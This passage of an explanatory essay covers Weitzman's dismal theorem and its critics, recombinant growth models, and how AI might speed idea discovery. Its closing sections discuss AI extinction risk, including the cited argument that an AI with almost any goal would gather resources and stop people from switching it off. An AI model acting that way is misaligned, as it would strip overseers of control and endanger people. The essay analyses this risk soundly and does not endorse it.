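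In *Climate Shock* (2015), Wagner and Weitzman gave a more moderate figure of roughly 10 percent for the chance that warming eventually exceeds 6°C if greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level before industrialisation was 280 parts per million.

Later evidence has narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. In 2021 the IPCC combined several kinds of evidence, much as Nordhaus had wanted, and put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C and the very likely range at 2 to 5°C. That leaves about a 5 percent chance of exceeding 5°C, whereas Weitzman had given about the same chance of exceeding 7°C. Including his extra feedback raises 5°C to about 7°C, so his odds for 10 and 20°C now look much too high. The figure in *Climate Shock* has held up better. At 700 parts per million, warming of 6°C requires a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, and the IPCC's ranges imply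 a 5 to 17 percent chance that sensitivity exceeds that level.

### Is catastrophe infinitely bad?

Critics disputed the theorem's premises as well as its numbers. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that it holds only under limited conditions. One condition is that the utility function, the formula that turns consumption into well-being, gives an infinite loss as consumption approaches zero. In his 2010 paper, Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under this utility function, society should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it were one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros, but no real society would do so.

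Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, similarly argued that if marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, has an upper limit, E[M] is finite even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can even justify spending more on cutting emissions than a fat-tailed one, depending on that limit and on the damage from warming.

Weitzman accepted that the infinity could be removed, as the floor D had already done in his own paper. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the infinity a "side show". He worried that anyone who cuts off the tail or limits the harm gets an answer that depends on where they set the cutoff or limit.

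The earlier example shows how much this can matter. In the table, η is still 2, the standard deviation is still 0.5, and the median forecast for future consumption is assumed to equal consumption today. The table gives the value of a sure unit of future consumption as a multiple of its value when λ is 1,000.

| λ | Survival level, as a share of today's consumption | Value with 10 observations | Value with 100 observations |
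|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1/1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | about 1/10,000 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | about 1/100,000 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1/1,000,000 | 34 | 1.0 |

The choice of floor makes no practical difference with 100 observations, but with ten it can change the answer thirtyfold, and nobody has a good reason for preferring one floor to another. So the dispute is largely about which case climate change resembles. Weitzman thought it was closer to the case with ten observations, because the world has never received so much greenhouse gas so quickly.

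Antony Millner reviewed the criticisms in 2013 and found the one about utility the most robust. He argued that economists could answer the others by extending Weitzman's model, but that they had neglected the partly ethical question of how bad a catastrophe would be. The usual measures of welfare also work poorly for disasters that change how many people exist. Millner proposed a measure drawn from population ethics that gives catastrophes less weight.

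### Is the tail really fat?

Nordhaus also rejected Weitzman's prior because it assumes almost complete ignorance of climate sensitivity, whereas scientists know a good deal about it from physics. He used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to estimate an upper limit of about 11°C. He suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C, in which case the theorem would no longer apply to warming.

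Weitzman had pointed out in the 2009 paper, however, that limiting temperature does not limit harm. In Nordhaus's own climate model, 10°C of warming would reduce world output by 19 percent. If this happened after two centuries of 2 percent growth, people would still be 44 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times. Weitzman found this hard to believe, although he acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant the formula for such high temperatures. He cited a 2010 study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber of the heat a human body can survive. At 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person in about six hours.

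Nordhaus looked for evidence on harm in economic history, using figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to measure how output per person changed over ten-year periods. It fell by more than 50 percent in 1.1 percent of the cases, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. Even so, with a typical estimate of the tail's shape, the expected value of an extra unit would become infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than most economists think realistic. This is useful evidence about national disasters, but it is weaker evidence about global ones, because a country in crisis can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, while the planet as a whole has no such outside help.

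### What the theorem can tell a government

In a 2014 note, John Horowitz and Andreas Lange argued that the infinite value applies only to the first small amount of consumption set aside for the future, and does not imply that society should set aside everything. Once there is a secure reserve, consumption cannot fall below it. If the reserve is 1 percent of today's consumption and η is 2, another unit set aside is worth at most 10,000 units today, however fat the tail. They are right about savings, but it is hard to imagine a reserve that would survive every catastrophe, and cutting emissions works differently, by making catastrophe less likely. The 83 percent in Weitzman's example is a finite payment to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

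Nordhaus noticed that the theorem contains no policy. It puts a value on sure consumption in a dangerous world, while a government needs to know how much a particular measure would reduce the danger. If nobody could deflect an approaching asteroid, the size of the disaster wouldn't affect what to do. Emissions cuts do affect the odds of catastrophe, but by how much depends on the shape of the tail of the distribution of warming. In 2011 Weitzman compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of climate sensitivity, both with a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. At 700 parts per million, the chance of reaching 10°C is 3.2 percent with the fat tail and 0.1 percent with the thin one. At 500, it falls to 0.83 percent with the fat tail and practically zero with the thin one.

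Another reply to Weitzman was that governments could wait, learn more and change course if the news was bad. He doubted they would have time. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. He supported research into geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere, which he saw as an emergency measure that had its own dangers.

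Estimates of what society should pay can be far below 83 percent. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2009) fitted thin-tailed distributions to published studies of warming and its economic effects. He found that society would generally give up less than 2 percent of consumption to limit warming, unless he assumed extreme values. Weitzman responded to such results by arguing that a government unsure which expert to believe should not simply average their advice. If one adviser tells a homeowner that fire insurance is unnecessary and an equally credible one recommends full cover, the homeowner has good reason to lean towards the second, because buying unneeded cover costs much less than being uninsured in a fire. By the same reasoning, Weitzman wanted faster cuts in emissions than the standard models recommended, though he admitted he could not say how much faster.

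## How ideas combine into new ideas, and what his work says about AI

Stern and Weitzman both used discount rates that depended on a forecast of economic growth, but neither forecast included an explanation of where growth comes from. Most economists attribute long-run growth to new ideas, and by the 1990s they had models in which research adds to a stock of knowledge. The weak point of these models was the formula linking research to knowledge, which economists had usually chosen because it produced steady growth.

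In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) tried to derive that formula from an account of how people get ideas. He had in mind the agricultural research station, which breeds better plants by crossing existing varieties. Another of his examples was Edison's scheme for lighting homes, which crossed the electric lamp with the gas distribution network. Each successful cross joins the stock of ideas available for further crosses.

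### More ideas than anyone can develop

A stock of 100 ideas contains 4,950 different pairs. If a tenth of them each yield a new idea, the stock grows to 595 ideas and there are 171,765 new pairs. If a tenth of those also yield new ideas, the next round has about 158 million new pairs. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, from the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, assumes that testing each pair costs $1 million. The first round then costs $5 billion, the second $172 billion and the third $158 trillion, which is more than seven times what the United States produced in 2020.

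A growing society therefore soon has far more possible ideas than it can afford to develop. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's function for the number of useful new ideas in a year as

Hπ(sY/H)

Here H is the number of new pairs, Y is output and s is the share of output that goes to research. Each pair gets sY/H in funding, and π is the probability that it succeeds with that amount. More funding raises the probability, but never at an increasing rate.

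Suppose the chance of success is 0.1x/(1 + x), where x is the spending per pair in millions of dollars. Then no amount of spending can raise the chance above one in ten.

| New pairs | Useful ideas from a $10 billion budget | Useful ideas from a $20 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4,950 | 331 | 397 |
| 171,765 | 945 | 1,791 |
| 158 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Doubling the budget yields only 20 percent more ideas when there are 4,950 pairs, but twice as many when there are 158 million. With the smaller budget, increasing the number of pairs from 171,765 to 158 million yields just 6 percent more ideas.

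In the long run the number of new ideas is therefore π′(0)sY, where π′(0) is how much the first dollar spent on a pair raises its chance of success. If society also invests a constant share s_K of its output in machines and buildings, then output, capital and ideas all end up growing at the same rate:

g = F(s_K, sLπ′(0))

F is the formula that gives output from capital and from labour multiplied by the stock of ideas, and L is the number of workers. The number of pairs no longer appears in the equation. If F is a Cobb-Douglas formula with a weight of one third on capital, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would grow at 3.2 percent after doubling the share it spends on research. Weitzman concluded that our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones is the main limit to growth.

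Growth stays this steady only if pairs of ideas remain equally hard to develop. If combining ideas gets harder as they become more complicated, growth can stop, and if it gets easier, growth can explode. Weitzman worked out the conditions for each case but could not say which one the world is in. He also took the share of output spent on research as given. Tsur and Zemel let society choose it, and found that a constant share is the best policy only in the long run. A country that starts with too little capital may never find research worth paying for, in which case it will stagnate.

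When there are too many ideas to develop, the order in which people try them matters. Weitzman's 1979 paper "Optimal Search for the Best Alternative" gives a rule for such choices. The rule applies when someone can investigate several unrelated options, pays to look at each, and will keep only the best. Each option has a reserve value z, set so that the expected gain above z equals the cost of looking. The searcher looks at the option with the highest z first, and stops once the best find so far is worth more than the z of every option left.

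Suppose one research project costs 20 and has an even chance of being worth 100. Its z is 60, because half of (100 − 60) is 20. A second project also costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of being worth 240. Its z is 140, so it should be tried first, although its average net return is lower, at 28 against 30. Starting with the second project yields 52 on average, while starting with the first yields at most 48. The order matters because someone who finds the 240 can stop and save the cost of the other project, while it is still worth trying for the 240 after finding the 100.

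### Jones's recipes

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, found it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that combinations play such a small part in the growth rate in Weitzman's model. In Jones's own model, N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, because each ingredient can be included or left out. Each recipe's productivity is drawn at random, and people use only the best recipe they have found. Most recipes are useless, and Jones repeats a story in which the economist George Akerlof compared the useless ones to chicken ice cream.

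After people have tried K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1 in K, so improvements quickly become rare. If the distribution of productivity has a thin tail, such as an exponential one, the productivity of the best of K recipes is roughly the natural logarithm of K, in suitable units. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best has a productivity of about 7. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and the best reaches about 14. Forty make about a trillion, and the best reaches about 28. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore doubles productivity, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, productivity does too.

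Weitzman and Jones reach steady growth by different routes. In Weitzman's model, growth is steady because research funding grows steadily. In Jones's, the explosion in the number of recipes offsets the growing rarity of better ones. Jones's result holds only if people can sift the recipes using almost no resources, since going from twenty ingredients to forty gives them a million times as many to sift. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that progress in Jones's model would slow down if every recipe took real resources to explore.

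Jones supports his model with the rising number of patents and academic publications. An earlier theory by Samuel Kortum, in which a few ideas are enormously better than the rest, implies that a constant flow of valuable ideas is enough for steady growth, whereas Jones's model requires the flow to keep increasing. Weitzman's does too, so this evidence doesn't help to choose between Jones's model and Weitzman's.

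### AI as a way to find useful combinations

If the difficulty of sifting combinations of ideas limits growth, a machine that sifts well could raise it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) modeled this in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*. They started from Weitzman's idea that new knowledge combines old knowledge, and thought growth theorists had neglected his paper.

In their model the world has A ideas, but a single researcher can reach only A^φ of them, where φ is less than one. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can reach 10 ideas out of 100, but only 100 out of 10,000. Ten ideas make 1,024 combinations. With Z combinations within reach, the researcher makes discoveries in proportion to

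(Z^θ − 1)/θ

where θ measures how well people can pick out the useful ones. For 1,024 combinations, this is 1,023 if θ is 1 and 62 if θ is 0.5. As θ approaches zero it falls to about 7, and discoveries then depend on how many ideas a researcher knows, with no bonus from the explosion of combinations.

Some AI tools, such as BenchSci, which searches millions of papers for the compounds an experimenter needs, give researchers access to more knowledge and so raise φ. Others, such as Atomwise, which predicts which molecules might make good drugs, raise θ. The long-run growth rate is λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the workforce and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's discoveries. If n is 1 percent and λ is 1, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 permanently lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year. Raising θ speeds up growth only temporarily, because Agrawal and colleagues assume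 that θ falls back to zero as combinations multiply.

The model's conclusion depends on that last assumption. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit, and Agrawal and colleagues say they find their version appealing partly because it avoids this. They defend the assumption by arguing that 266 ideas make about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could check them all. But a good researcher doesn't check them all. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never even entered his mind. AI wouldn't need to check them all either if it could get better at ignoring useless combinations as fast as their number grows, but the model assumes that it can't.

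Weitzman's own formula implies a more lasting gain from a single improvement in AI. If AI halved the cost of developing an idea, π′(0) would double, and growth in the earlier example would rise permanently from 2 to 3.2 percent. In Weitzman's model, 1 percent more output always produces 1 percent more ideas. In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, 1 percent more knowledge makes each researcher less than 1 percent more productive in the long run, so the effect of a one-off improvement fades.

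Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. They draw on Weitzman's 1998 idea that each successful combination makes others possible. In their model, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but pay better when they succeed, because the firm holds a more valuable monopoly until a rival comes up with something new. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals, so each monopoly ends sooner.

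Bazzichi and colleagues find that some automation encourages bolder research but too much discourages it, and that firms stop combining distant ideas altogether when AI does all the research. This follows almost directly from how they measure the power of AI in research. They multiply a term for its productivity by α^κ(1 − α)^(1 − κ), where α is the share of research tasks that AI performs and κ is a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, this factor is 0.5 when AI does half the tasks, 0.3 when it does 90 percent, and zero when it does them all. By this measure, AI that does every task has no power, however productive it is.

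They justify the formula with evidence that AI draws researchers towards fields that already have plenty of data, and with the concern that teams using similar tools will converge on the same ideas. Some of this evidence is poor. They rely on a 2024 paper about materials scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but in 2025 MIT, where he had been a student, said it had no confidence in the paper's data. Their other evidence is a poor guide to what AI could do alone, because it is about people using AI as a tool and dates from 2021 to 2024, when AI was much weaker.

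### Weitzman's two remarks on AI

Weitzman mentioned AI only in two lists of possible catastrophes. He left no known views on AI policy or AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The first remark is in the 2009 paper that contains the dismal theorem, where Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" with biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and strangelets, which are hypothetical particles that might swallow the Earth. He accepted that each might deserve its own application of the theorem. But he did not feel that any was "nearly as critical" as climate change, and conceded that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

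He defended the ranking with arguments about genetically modified crops and asteroids, but gave none about computers. Genetically modified crops worried him less because countless mutations have already arisen in nature over millions of years, so a gene that people find useful is unlikely to take over in the wild. Asteroids worried him less because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. He reckoned that warming of more than 20°C was thousands of times more likely than a very large impact, though this estimate relied on his outdated odds for such warming.

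Wagner and Weitzman (2015) returned to the list in *Climate Shock* and added "robots". They wrote that autonomous robots taking over the world "certainly hasn't happened before", and that if forced to name a probability they would call it "very, very small". They treated strangelets the same way, but for strangelets they could cite physicists who had calculated upper limits on the risk, from 0.0000002 to 0.002 percent. They had no such calculation for robots, and admitted that they were "no experts" on any catastrophe other than climate change.

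The argument from precedent fits badly with the dismal theorem, in which a shortage of data is a reason for more concern. Ten years without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with a risk as high as 26 percent a year. A century without one is compatible with a risk as high as 3 percent a year. Years that passed before anyone had built a machine capable of taking over provide little evidence about what such a machine would do. In 2009 Weitzman had described greenhouse gas emissions as a "first-ever planetary experiment" and found the lack of precedent alarming. He should have found it alarming in the case of such a machine too, unless he had some other reason to think the risk was small.

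He could have replied that prior knowledge can also limit a risk. In his model, more of it (a higher k) thins the tail just as more observations do. Genetically modified crops were his example of a high k. For AI, similar knowledge might be that computers need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people control. But theory also gives reasons to worry. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out the standard argument that a machine with almost any goal will do better at it by gathering resources and preventing people from switching it off. And nothing like natural selection has tested variants of AI over millions of years.

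*Climate Shock* also tests a risk by comparing how much experts and the public worry about it, and AI now does badly on that test. Wagner and Weitzman were reassured that the best biotechnology scientists worried less than the public about modified crops, and troubled that the best climate scientists worried more than the public about warming. Among pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent and Yann LeCun has put it at zero, according to Growiec and Prettner. These are guesses, and when experts disagree this much, it is hard to defend calling the risk "very, very small" on intuition alone.

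### When the dismal theorem would apply to AI

None of this proves that the theorem covers AI. For it to apply, the possible losses would have to extend to nearly everything people consume, as Weitzman thought the losses from warming might. A disaster confined to one industry or country would not qualify, because the rest of the world's wealth would limit the damage. Marginal utility would also need to have no upper limit, which is the premise Weitzman's critics attacked most effectively.

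The other requirement is that analysts must use very few observations to estimate how widely outcomes could vary, without prior knowledge that practically excludes the widest variation. Mathematically, their initial belief in a spread of size s must not fall faster than every power of s as s grows. This fits a question like how much of today's consumption would survive if AI systems came to run most of the economy, but not whether AI will kill everyone. That question has a yes-or-no answer, so it has a probability but no tail, and ordinary expected utility is enough to analyze it.

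AI also differs from warming in that it could make people enormously richer. In Weitzman's example of giving up 83 percent of consumption, such riches add little to well-being, which is 1,000 at today's consumption and can never exceed 1,001. Even unlimited wealth would therefore justify only a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. If well-being had no upper limit, people would accept more risk.

Growiec and Prettner do this kind of calculation for AI. They choose the probabilities, so their method resembles Weitzman's 83 percent example more than his theorem. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, but society should accept it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. Even without a ceiling on well-being, they find that society would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

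They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. They may be right, but their figures are for removing the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do. As with the dismal theorem, a government would still need to know how much another billion dollars of safety research would reduce the danger.
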